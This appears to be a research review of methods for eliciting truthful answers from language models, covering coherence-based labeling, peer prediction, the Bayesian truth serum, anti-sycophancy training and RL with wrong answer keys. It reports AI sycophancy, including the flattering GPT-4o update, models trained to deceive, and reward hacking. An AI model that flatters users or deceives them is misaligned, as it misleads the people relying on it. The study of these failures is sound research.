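Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on a task they designed to be impossible. They counted any poem containing the word "sun" as better than any poem without it, and asked the model to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing, because the rule was unrelated to what the model had learned about good poems.

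*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that covers both ICM's success and this failure. It defines coherence as the joint probability that a pretrained model assigns to a whole set of its answers, and treats maximizing coherence as choosing the simplest set, as measured by the pretrained model. Such a method should find the true answers where the model's prior favors them, because it uses no labels that could compete with the model's prior knowledge, as they did in the Pomeranian example.

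### When another feature is more prominent than the truth

A pretrained model's prior covers many features besides truth, such as who said something and which political side would say it. Canavan and colleagues tested whether label-free methods could pick out these features instead of truth. They also tested whether probes trained only on an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, generalized to harder questions.

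In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. The researchers added a sentence saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, so the professor was right half the time. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Changing one solution's punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the verb tense usually lowered it by less than 2.

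This failure differs from the one in OpenAI's experiment, which put the labeler's opinion in the prompt. The training labels in that experiment always matched the opinion, so repeating it reduced the loss. Canavan and colleagues' test did not reward agreement with the professor. The methods picked up the professor's view because it was prominent, as Alice's had been.

The second test used political statements labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning, with no correlation between the two labels. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, most methods still matched political leaning better. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes. The results were similar for online comments. When the prompt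 asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods tracked whether it was toxic about as well as, or better than, whether it was explicit.

The third test mixed math solutions with political claims that have no settled answer, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give very high or very low scores to the math solutions and middling scores to the political claims. Canavan and colleagues measured what share of the spread in scores came from the math. The share would be close to 100% if every political claim got the same middling score, and 50% if the scores for both kinds of question had the same distribution. No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some were good at ranking correct math solutions above incorrect ones.

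Combining many probes, or training on the easy task and the unlabeled hard one together, helped in some of these tests but not reliably. The researchers didn't test fine-tuning methods or the confidence losses used in weak-to-strong training, so their results don't show how well OpenAI's method would resist the influence of a prominent professor. They also replaced ICM with a related method that needs less compute, in which the model relabels examples several times, using its previous labels as a guide each time.

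Developers would have trouble noticing these failures on a task with no correct labels, because a method that has found the wrong feature gives answers that look as consistent and confident as those of a method that has found the right one. Canavan and colleagues could see that a method was following political leaning because they had the correct labels.

### Peer prediction

Mutual prediction uses disagreement between respondents as evidence about who knows more. It is based on peer prediction, the family of payment schemes that inspired peer loss. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to evaluating and training language models.

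In slides on the work, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea with a geometry problem, which asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, because the small circle's center travels around a circle of radius 4, though the obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii. The problem appeared on the 1982 SAT, an American college entrance exam, and the person who set it also got it wrong.

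Suppose Alice answers 4 and Bob answers 3, and each then guesses the other's answer. Alice knows the common mistake, so she guesses that Bob said 3. Bob sees no reason for any other answer, so he guesses that Alice also said 3. Someone who can't do the geometry can still see that only Alice guessed correctly. In this case, mutual prediction would have favored the right answer over the official key.

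If the reward depends on who predicts whom, however, Alice can make herself unpredictable by answering at random. Qiu and colleagues therefore have a third model, which they call the expert, make the predictions. The expert estimates the probability of Bob's answer before and after reading Alice's, and Alice earns

log(probability after) − log(probability before).

If Alice's answer raises the expert's probability for Bob's answer from 0.2 to 0.4, she earns log 2, or about 0.69. If it misleads the expert and lowers the probability to 0.1, she loses 0.69. Every participant takes a turn in Alice's position and in Bob's. The answers include full reasoning, usually several hundred words, so an explanation of a common mistake can help the expert predict who will make it.

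The main theorem is that if everyone else answers honestly, no participant can expect a higher reward from answering dishonestly, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. "Honestly" means giving one's own answer unchanged, whether or not it is correct. The theorem assumes that the participants and experts all start with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. A second theorem drops this assumption but gives only an approximate guarantee. It also requires many participants and experts, with beliefs drawn from the same population.

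Both theorems concern one participant who considers lying alone, not a group that agrees to lie together. According to the slides, Alice also earns nothing for reporting something that neither Bob nor the expert knows anything about, because it doesn't help the expert predict Bob. A large and varied group makes both problems less likely, but the slides describe that remedy as more of a heuristic than a solution.

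Qiu and colleagues first damaged Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had four copies of the ordinary model answer questions, with one copy instructed to deceive, and scored the answers by peer prediction. The expert, SmolLM-135M, was about a sixtieth of the size of the model being trained. Finally, they trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

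This is a good result for such a weak grader, but the setup was favorable. The damaged model could answer correctly before the deceptive fine-tuning, and three of the four participants were honest. The same training made little difference when the researchers applied it to the ordinary model. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that peer prediction can undo trained deception than that it can correct honest mistakes.

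A weaker expert often worked better than a strong one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out the answer alone, so it learns little from Alice, while a weak one relies on her, so her lies hurt its performance more. In one comparison, scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of 0.19 with whether an answer was correct, while scores from a 7-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of −0.16. A 7-billion-parameter model that judged answers directly reached 0.24.

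The correlation between average score and average accuracy across sets of questions also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where sets with higher scores tended to have less accurate answers.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist and economist Dražen Prelec proposed a different scheme in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. An answer scores higher when it is more common than respondents predicted.

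Let *x* be the share of respondents who give a particular answer and *y* the average prediction of that share (a geometric mean). A respondent who gives that answer earns an information score of

log(*x* / *y*).

If 30% of respondents give an answer but the average prediction was 15%, each respondent who gave it earns log(0.30 / 0.15), or about 0.69. If everyone predicted the same 15% to 85% split, each of the other 70% earns log(0.70 / 0.85), or about −0.19.

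Respondents also receive a prediction score, which is the sum over all answers of the actual share times log(predicted share / actual share). The score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. In this example, everyone scores 0.3 × log(0.15 / 0.30) + 0.7 × log(0.85 / 0.70), or about −0.07.

The scheme favors honesty because people's own opinions affect what they expect of others. Suppose that either 70% or 30% of a crowd believes a statement, and both cases are equally likely. Someone who believes the statement should treat their own belief as evidence for the first case and give that case a 70% chance. Believers therefore expect 58% of the crowd to answer "true", and nonbelievers expect 42%.

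If 70% believe the statement, the average prediction for "true" is about 53%. "True" then scores 0.28 and "false" scores −0.43. If only 30% believe it, the two scores swap. A believer who gives the first case a 70% chance can expect to score about 0.07 by answering "true" and about −0.2 by answering "false".

Prelec's result, that honest answers and predictions are everyone's best response to an honest crowd, rests on several assumptions:

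- Respondents share the same initial beliefs about how the crowd's answers are distributed.
- Each respondent treats their own opinion as one random draw from that distribution, and different opinions lead to different beliefs about the crowd.
- Respondents try to earn as much as possible.
- The crowd is large.

None of them says that the majority, or anyone else, is right.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, August 2026) used the truth serum as a reward for training a language model. Each prompt contained a true/false question and a user's opinion. SmolLM3-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, produced 64 responses to each question, and these served as the crowd. Each response gave an answer and predicted the percentage of people who would say "true". Training favored the responses that scored above the group's average, without using the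 correct answers.

Mytsyk and colleagues measured sycophancy as the share of questions on which adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer. It fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the user's opinion in the prompt rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by 2 points. Directly rewarding correct answers reduced sycophancy to 5%. The test had only 100 questions, and the researchers trained each version once. Training took about 80 times as much computation as supervised methods that teach a model to resist a mistaken user.

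This method separates the model's answer from its prediction of other answers, as the Alignment Forum reader proposed doing with the truth and the label. The separation is imperfect because the model was prompted to predict what people would say, but its score depended on its own other responses.

The method didn't transfer well to other models. On the same test, sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B barely changed or changed too little to rule out chance. It fell in Phi-3-mini, but that model later began giving the same answer whether or not the user had expressed a view, with accuracy near 50%. The researchers went back to an earlier version, which they chose using the correct answers.

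SmolLM3 also collapsed onto a single answer without the prediction score. If most responses are "true" but the predictions underestimate that share, "true" earns a reward for being more common than predicted, which makes it more common still. The prediction score normally limits this by pushing the predictions toward the actual shares.

The theory doesn't explain all of the improvement. Training on the prediction score alone, which doesn't depend on which answer a response gives, reduced sycophancy by 14 points, compared with 19 for the full reward. Mytsyk and colleagues also tried the robust truth serum, a variant for which honesty is provably the best response even in small groups, but it didn't reduce sycophancy significantly. The peer truth serum, which has a weaker guarantee, reduced it by 15 points. The researchers suspect that giving larger rewards for rarer answers matters more than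 the honesty guarantee, but the robust version's rewards were also much noisier.

If every response gave the opposite of what the model believed, and every prediction changed to match, the scores would be the same as for honest responses. Mytsyk and colleagues expect training to avoid this outcome because the model starts out mostly honest and any mixture of honest and inverted responses scores lower than either one alone.

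### An error that every respondent shares

Suppose every respondent believes that the rolling circle turns three times. A CCS probe has zero loss whether it marks "three" as true and "not three" as false or the reverse. CCS could find the right answer only if the model's activations represented it more prominently than the mistake.

ICM would probably strengthen the mistake. Under the same false rule, a circle of radius 1 turns five times when it rolls around a circle of radius 5, and seven times when it rolls around a circle of radius 7. Labels that follow this rule don't contradict each other, and each makes the others easier to predict.

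Scoring by coherence may correct a mistake that most people make if the model doesn't share it. ICM scored 90.9% on TruthfulQA, where many of the wrong answers are popular misconceptions, which shows that a pretrained model can separate what people often say from what is true. The questions or their answers may have been in the model's training text, which Wen and colleagues couldn't check. Even so, this is the best evidence that coherence can correct human labelers. Coherence doesn't help with errors that the model learned from people and treats as true.

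Peer prediction can penalize a lone respondent who gets the problem right. Suppose the expert gives Bob a 60% chance of answering 3. Reading another respondent's answer of 3 might raise this to 80%, so that answer scores log(0.8 / 0.6), or 0.29. Reading the correct answer, 4, might lower it to 30%, for a score of −0.69. The correct respondent does better only if the expert understands from the explanation that 3 is the usual mistake.

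Qiu and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested groups that included liars. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. A much smaller expert did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four lied. The scores depend only on the answers, so a group that gave the same answers by honest mistake would get the same scores.

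The truth serum gives a unanimous error a score of zero. If all 64 responses answer 3 and predict that every response will answer 3, each gets an information score of log(1 / 1) = 0 and a prediction score of 0. No response scores above the group's average, so training doesn't change the model. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs.

The truth serum can do better than a majority vote if a few respondents know the answer. Suppose the correct answer is 4. 20% of respondents say 4 and correctly predict that 20% will, while the other 80% say 3 and predict that only 5% will say 4. The geometric mean of the predictions for 4 is then 6.6%, so the correct answer earns log(0.20 / 0.066), or about 1.1, and the popular one earns −0.14. But these scores depend only on the percentages. If 20% held a false belief and everyone made the same predictions,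 the false belief would also earn 1.1.

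## Teaching assistants to hold a correct answer against a mistaken user

The truth-serum reward made one model less likely to change its answer when a user stated an opinion. But the user is usually not the grader. Suppose a user writes that 7 × 8 is 54 and the model replies "56". Grading against an answer key would reward that reply. Raters who prefer replies that agree with the user would give it a lower reward, and only in that case does the model contradict its grader as well as the user.

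Most remedies for sycophancy use a grader that has the correct answer instead of raters who favor agreement. They can teach a model to disagree with mistaken users, but they give little evidence about what it would do if the grader were wrong.

### How a preference for agreement enters the reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief and sort possible replies into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it.

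RLHF raises the probability of high-reward replies but penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behavior. In an idealized version, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

(old probability) × exp(β × reward),

where β is the strength of the optimization. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. With β = 1, it will agree 54% of the time, and with β = 2, 76%. A model that started out agreeing only 1% of the time would reach just 7% at β = 2, so a model that is already confident of the facts has less to lose.

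Real rewards also vary among the agreeing replies and among the correcting ones. In the general case, agreement becomes more common if the average of exp(β × reward) is higher for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. When optimization is light, comparing the average rewards is enough.

Those rewards are learned from the raters' choices. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting reply, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing one, and average over the pairs. If this average is positive, the learned reward favors agreement on average. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can represent the raters' preferences exactly. If the model can only approximate them, the raters' bias toward agreement has to be larger than the resulting error for the result to hold.

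Raters can produce a positive average without favoring one side of a debate. They may prefer "yes, coffee is bad for you" when the user believes that and "no, coffee is fine" when the user believes the opposite. This error is systematic because a model can tell from the user's message which answer the raters will prefer.

Raters can also prefer agreement most of the time and still produce a reward that penalizes it, because a few overwhelming defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose a user is wrong about a medicine, and the model has one correcting reply and ten equally common agreeing ones. Raters prefer nine of the agreeing replies to the correction 60% of the time. The tenth recommends a dangerous dose, and they prefer it only 1% of the time. The average is

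[9 × log(0.6/0.4) + log(0.01/0.99)] / 10 ≈ −0.09.

Raters chose agreement in 54% of these comparisons, yet agreeing replies have a lower average reward. In this example, if half the model's replies agree at the start, weak optimization (β = 0.05) lowers that share very slightly, but stronger optimization (β = 1) raises it to about 57% because it mostly eliminates the dangerous reply and promotes the nine popular ones.

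Raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions do the most harm when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, but they didn't test this.

One study tested how often public reward models favor agreement. The researchers took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then generated several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Generating more replies made the model agree more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less often on the others.

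Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a mistaken user. In the first example, a penalty of 1 cancels the advantage of agreeing and leaves agreement at 30%. They prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in sycophancy with the smallest possible change to the result of ordinary training. The penalty doesn't reduce sycophancy that existed before training, and they didn't train a model with it. It also requires an auditor who knows that the user is wrong, and a way to detect agreement. Detection is hard when a reply agrees only by what it emphasizes or leaves out, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

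### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release.

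Here users did some of the grading, by rating replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues suspect this arrangement is the worst. They cite OpenAI's account as consistent with their theory, although the account doesn't make clear how much of the change came from the ratings alone.

OpenAI later changed the reward when it trained GPT-5. It scored replies for sycophancy and used those scores as a reward signal, which is similar to an agreement penalty.

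### Examples in which the user's opinion carries no information

Developers can also teach a model to ignore users' opinions by fine-tuning it on examples in which the opinion has nothing to do with the correct answer. In 2023, Wei, Huang and colleagues at Google did this with simple synthetic data that paired each claim with a user's opinion of it. Copying the user gets no better than chance on such data, so a model has to judge the claim itself to do better.

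The training data included only claims that the model could already judge correctly when no user gave an opinion. If the model can identify a claim as false, its judgment predicts the label and the user's opinion doesn't, so training strengthens its reliance on its own judgment. If the model can't judge the claim, neither its answer nor the user's opinion predicts the label. The model can then only guess or memorize the label, and training doesn't teach it when to trust its own judgment over the user's.

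The same choice may make a model too dismissive. The training data never include a question where the user knows something the model doesn't, and the model learns from them that users' opinions carry no information. Real users are often right, and their opinions are especially useful when the model is wrong.

### Over-correction and what SMART rewards

In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model accepted a correction from an unsure user. They collected 1,000 questions that the model had answered incorrectly when no user gave an opinion, and added to each one "I think the answer is [correct answer]", followed by "I am not sure".

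Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy data of Wei and colleagues' kind accepted only 27.4 to 46.7% of these valid corrections. Models trained with SMART, Beigi and colleagues' own method, accepted 64.8 to 79.6%. The results for one of the three models, Qwen2.5-7B, show why it takes both kinds of test to judge a method:

| Method | Correct answers when the user suggests a wrong one (%) | Valid corrections accepted (%) |
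|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | 7.5 | 73.3 |
| Fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy data | 21.6 | 46.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 37.0 | 50.2 |
| SMART | 50.3 | 79.6 |

Without any suggestion from the user, the original model was right 56.7% of the time. When it reasoned step by step, it accepted most of the user's corrections but also most of the user's mistakes, so its high acceptance rate came mainly from deference. The comparison doesn't include the original model's acceptance rate without special prompting, so it's hard to say exactly how much fine-tuning lowered that rate.

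SMART rewards individual steps of reasoning as well as the final answer. It uses a tree search to generate many lines of reasoning for each question, trying more continuations where the model is uncertain about the next step. Each step earns a reward for how much it reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer. For example, if the model is split evenly between two answers, its uncertainty is 1 bit. A step that makes it 90% confident in one of them lowers that to about 0.47 bits, so the step earns about 0.53 before SMART rescales the rewards within each line of reasoning. A correct final answer earns a further 1.

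Beigi and colleagues intend the step reward to measure progress toward the correct answer, but their approximation measures only how concentrated the model's probabilities are. A step toward 90% confidence in the wrong answer concentrates them as much as a step toward 90% confidence in the right one. The reward for the final answer therefore has to separate useful reasoning from confident mistakes.

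The final stage uses reinforcement learning to make the better lines of reasoning more likely. On the questions with wrong suggestions, SMART reached 50.3%, compared with 32.8% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same reasoning.

It is less clear why SMART models accept more corrections. In Beigi and colleagues' training problems, the user is mistaken, either putting an error into the question or challenging a correct answer. A model could do well on such problems by ignoring users, and reinforcement learning on final answers alone did produce low acceptance rates. Rewarding each step may make the model consider the user's suggestion before it decides.

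In the over-correction test, the users were always right and the model had always been wrong, so a model that deferred to users whenever it was unsure would score well. Suggesting wrong answers to the same 1,000 questions would show whether the model was evaluating the suggestions or just deferring on hard questions.

### Training on both good and bad challenges

If a user in the training data is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, a model can't earn the most reward by always agreeing or always refusing. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2025) used this idea in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They generated dialogues about trivia questions, some with persuasion toward the right answer and some toward a wrong one, and trained models to accept the first kind and resist the second. Models trained on only one kind over-corrected, either refusing or giving in too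 much.

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, have the model write its own challenges. They call the method self-disagreement, and each training exchange has three parts:

1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate context, the same model argues against that answer, even if it seems correct. It doesn't see the answer key.
3. The model reads the challenge, says whether the challenge's answer is correct, and then gives a final answer.

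The challenges were correct on 38% of the training questions where the first answer was wrong, so always rejecting them was not the best strategy. Abbasloo and Cheng trained only on questions that the original model answered correctly between 5 and 60% of the time. The model would have little to correct on easier questions and would rarely have a correct answer to defend on harder ones.

Rewards are based on an answer key. The model earns 1 for a correct first answer and 0.4 for a correct verdict on the challenge. A correct final answer earns 1, or 2 if both the first answer and the challenge were wrong. The model loses 0.5 for giving up a correct answer, which Abbasloo and Cheng call capitulation, and 0.5 for rejecting a correct challenge and ending on a wrong answer, which they call stubbornness. Writing the challenge earns nothing, so the model has no incentive to write weak ones.

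These amounts balance when exactly one side is right:

| First answer | Challenge | Reward for the right decision | Reward for the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.4 | −0.5 |

The right decision earns 1.9 more than the wrong one in either case, so the model does best to choose whichever of the two answers it thinks is more likely to be correct. A reward without a contradiction bonus produces the same 50% threshold.

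Abbasloo and Cheng tested the method on 327 new questions. The original Qwen3-8B abandoned a correct first answer on 10.3% of them when it challenged its own answer. After training with the full reward, the rate fell to 1.0%. It was 2.9% after training that required a verdict but didn't reward the model for getting it right. Both versions were trained with a reward for a correct final answer, so most of the drop doesn't depend on rewarding the verdict. After training that rewarded only the first answer, the rate was about 14%.

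The trained model also withstood repeated challenges better. In an extended test with three rounds, it answered 70.0% of the questions correctly in every round, compared with 50.2% for the original model.

A low capitulation rate could simply mean that a model never changes its mind. Abbasloo and Cheng therefore gave each model the same first answers and the same challenges from 17 models. They then looked at the cases where only one side was right:

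| Version of Qwen3-8B | Holds when the first answer is right (%) | Yields when the challenge is right (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.4 | 84.0 | 68.7 |
| Original, told firmly to keep its answer | 59.5 | 81.1 | 70.3 |
| Trained on first answers only | 51.7 | 85.1 | 68.4 |
| Self-disagreement, verdict unpaid | 83.2 | 65.9 | 74.6 |
| Self-disagreement, verdict paid | 89.4 | 58.3 | 73.8 |

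Self-disagreement improved the mean by about 5 points, so it improved the model's decisions. But it also made the model much more likely to hold its answer, and the model now rejects about four in ten valid challenges. Rewarding the verdict raised the rate of holding by 6.2 points and lowered the rate of yielding by 7.6 points, with no clear change in the mean. The fall in capitulation from 2.9% to 1.0% may therefore come more from a stronger tendency to hold than from better judgment.

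The size of the penalties also shifts this balance. Abbasloo and Cheng trained two models with the stubbornness penalty raised from 0.5 to 2. By the arithmetic above, a model trained this way should hold only when its first answer is at least 64% likely to be the correct one of the two. These models held less often and yielded more often, but their mean rate didn't change detectably, so the higher penalty moved the threshold without improving their ability to tell good challenges from bad ones.

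The content of the challenge matters too. In another version, Abbasloo and Cheng replaced every challenge in training with a fixed passage that questioned the answer's rigor without naming a mistake or proposing an alternative. Accuracy after a challenge rose by an average of 2.7 points across nine benchmarks, compared with 5.9 for the full method. A model trained on a fixed objection can learn to withstand pressure, but not to recognize when a challenge is right.

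Abbasloo and Cheng also tested the model released by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, which started from Llama 3.1 8B. When challenged by an outside model, it held correct answers 38.7% of the time, up from 23.6% for the original, but it accepted 69.5% of correct challenges, down from 84.2%. The mean of the two rates hardly changed, going from 53.9% to 54.1%. Self-disagreement training on the same original model raised the mean to 59.8%. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two methods used different training data and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had designed theirs for short trivia answers rather than multi-step problems.

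### What automated researchers found

Sycophancy was the hardest of the ten alignment failures in the August 2026 follow-up to Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong search. Chen and colleagues assigned five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to each failure. The agents proposed training methods and tested them on small models. For sycophancy, they used Qwen3.5-2B, and the tests included factual questions with a user's opinion, requests for feedback, and accounts of personal conflicts.

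The best of the agents' 221 methods for reducing sycophancy closed 26% of the gap between the untrained model's scores and perfect ones. The best of four ideas from experienced researchers closed 12%, but those researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas as the agents could. The agents closed 82% of the gap for deception and 96% for reward hacking.

The 26% is a geometric mean over several benchmarks, so one poor result can lower it sharply. For example, a method that closed 50%, 50% and 7% of the gap on three benchmarks would also score 26%. The low figure may therefore reflect a poor result on one benchmark rather than weak progress on all of them. The best method also reduced sycophancy on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

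The agents explored very little for this problem. In 98% of their methods, the model learned from its own non-sycophantic answers, following Wei and colleagues. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another model judged sufficiently novel, the best method closed 34% of the gap on the benchmark. But in conversations with an AI auditor that tried to provoke sycophancy, this method did worse than the less novel one and only slightly better than no training.

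The agents' best method for deception uses paired prompts, which would also suit sycophancy training. The prompts in each pair are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The model learns to continue from the true statement and to correct the false one. A model that always contradicted the prompt would fail on half the examples.

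### Telling better judgment from a habit of refusing

A test that includes only mistaken users can't distinguish a model with good judgment from one that never changes its answer. Adding correct users solves this, but the overall accuracy then depends on how often the users are right. Using the rates in the Qwen3-8B table, suppose that only one side is right in each dispute:

| Share of challenges that are right | Original model's accuracy (%) | Accuracy after self-disagreement, verdict paid (%) | Accuracy if a model always holds (%) |
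|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 86 | 90 |
| 50% | 69 | 74 | 50 |
| 90% | 81 | 61 | 10 |

If these rates stayed the same, the trained model would do better than the original only when fewer than about 58% of challenges were right. A developer whose users are mostly experts might prefer the original model. Reporting the rates of holding and yielding separately lets developers work out which model suits their users.

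Abbasloo and Cheng also combine the two rates into an odds ratio, which is the odds that a model holds its answer when it should, divided by the odds that it holds when it shouldn't. A model that ignores challenges, or holds at random, has a ratio of 1 however often it holds. The ratio was about 6 for the original Qwen3-8B and 12 after self-disagreement training. Without a reward for the verdict it was about 10, so on this measure rewarding the verdict helped somewhat, although the mean of the two rates shows no gain.

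A more direct check is to make the original model switch answers as rarely as the trained model, then compare their accuracy. Telling the original model to keep its answer barely changed how often it switched, so Abbasloo and Cheng artificially raised the probability of its first answer until the two rates matched. On Gemma-2 9B, the trained model was still 7.5 points more accurate against challenges from one outside model and 4.4 points more accurate against those from another. Its advantage must therefore come partly from keeping its answer at the right times more often. The gap was larger on Qwen3-8B, but there the researchers had to use stronger adjustments than they had planned.

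A model that passes these tests may still give the user's argument little weight. It could compare the probabilities it assigns to the two answers and choose the more probable one, whatever reasons the user gives. According to Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' own analysis, their training taught the model to do this. Researchers could test whether a model weighs the argument by keeping the question and both answers the same and changing only whether the user's reasoning is sound.

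## Reinforcement learning with wrong answer keys and wrong majorities

Most of the training that taught assistants to stick to a correct answer relied on answer keys, which are sometimes wrong. Zhu and Kang, for example, had to correct 62% of the keys for a set of database questions. With a wrong key, the model is rewarded for making the key's mistake and gets nothing for a correct answer. The harm depends largely on how often the model already makes that mistake.

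### What a wrong key does to a group of answers

Most recent training of this kind uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the grader gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

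Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the correct answer is 12, the key says 15, and the model writes eight answers:

| Answers that say 15 | Advantage of each 15 | Advantage of every other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none |

If none of the eight answers is 15, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. If one is, training strongly reinforces it and makes the other seven less likely, including any that correctly say 12. A model that answers 15 1% of the time will do so at least once in about 8% of groups, and a model that does so 10% of the time will in about 57%.

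This is why training reinforces an error less when the model is less likely to make it, as in the speech-recognition study *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*. The reward measures how closely a transcript matches one written by another model, the teacher. If none of the sampled transcripts contains the teacher's wrong word, they all lose the same amount of reward, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the average. The paper calls this protection "self-limiting rather than self-correcting" because training still reinforces the wrong word if it does appear in a sample.

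When trained on the weakest teacher's transcripts, the student had a word error rate of 32.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 14.1% after GRPO. The fine-tuned students copied nearly all of the teachers' wrong words. GRPO students copied 27% of them in transcripts with more than ten errors, but 68% in transcripts with only one. The student benefited from GRPO despite an error rate of 66% before training. Its mistakes were mostly different from the teacher's. Fine-tuning before GRPO removed much of the benefit, because the teacher's errors then appeared in more than 95% of the sampled transcripts.

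*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* calls a wrong answer key "active" if the model can produce that answer and "inactive" if it can't. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 math problems, some of which had wrong keys. The active keys were wrong answers the model had just given, and the inactive keys were strings it was unlikely to write. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on six math benchmarks.

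| Share of wrong keys | Accuracy with inactive keys (%) | Accuracy with active keys (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Inactive keys also did harm, because the model learned nothing from those questions, but only active keys made the model worse than it was before training. At intermediate shares of wrong keys, active and inactive keys did similar damage in math, but active keys did more damage on three tests of other subjects. When half the keys were wrong, the model scored 49.1% on those tests with active keys and 57.2% with inactive ones.

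The paper's remedy replaces an answer key with the model's own most common answer if that answer steadily gains probability. When half the keys were active errors, this raised math accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9%. When 90% were active errors, accuracy reached only 25.1%, about where the model had started.

### How much noise the training tolerates

For a grader that errs at random, the useful quantity is again the gap between what correct and incorrect answers earn on average, which equals one minus the sum of the two error rates. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes graders by the same two rates and examines whether learning collapses beyond some level of noise. *Checking the Checkers* reviews a simplified mathematical analysis that puts the threshold at a gap of zero. Above zero the model learns more slowly, at zero it drifts, and below zero it gets worse.

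Some experiments fit this prediction well. In one that the review describes, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, so the gap was only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, compared with 75.9% without the flips. When they flipped the rewards for half the questions, it learned nothing. In the 40% experiment, training pushed the model away from the correct answer on each flipped question, so its improvement presumably carried over from the other 60%.

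The gap doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions were flipped. The two kinds of error also aren't equally harmful. In an experiment on writing programs, the score was 20.8 without these errors. With a gap of 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of incorrect ones.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied why some models tolerate wrong labels better than others. Qwen models kept improving at math and science despite noisy rewards. On graph problems, which are rare in pretraining text, Qwen's results got worse once half or more of the labels were wrong, and so did Llama's in math. Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with correct ones, which suggests it was memorizing answers.

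The models that failed often gave the rewarded answer after reasoning that didn't support it. After Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on worked-out reasoning, it could learn from noisy rewards, which it had failed to do before. Fine-tuning on final solutions alone didn't have this effect.

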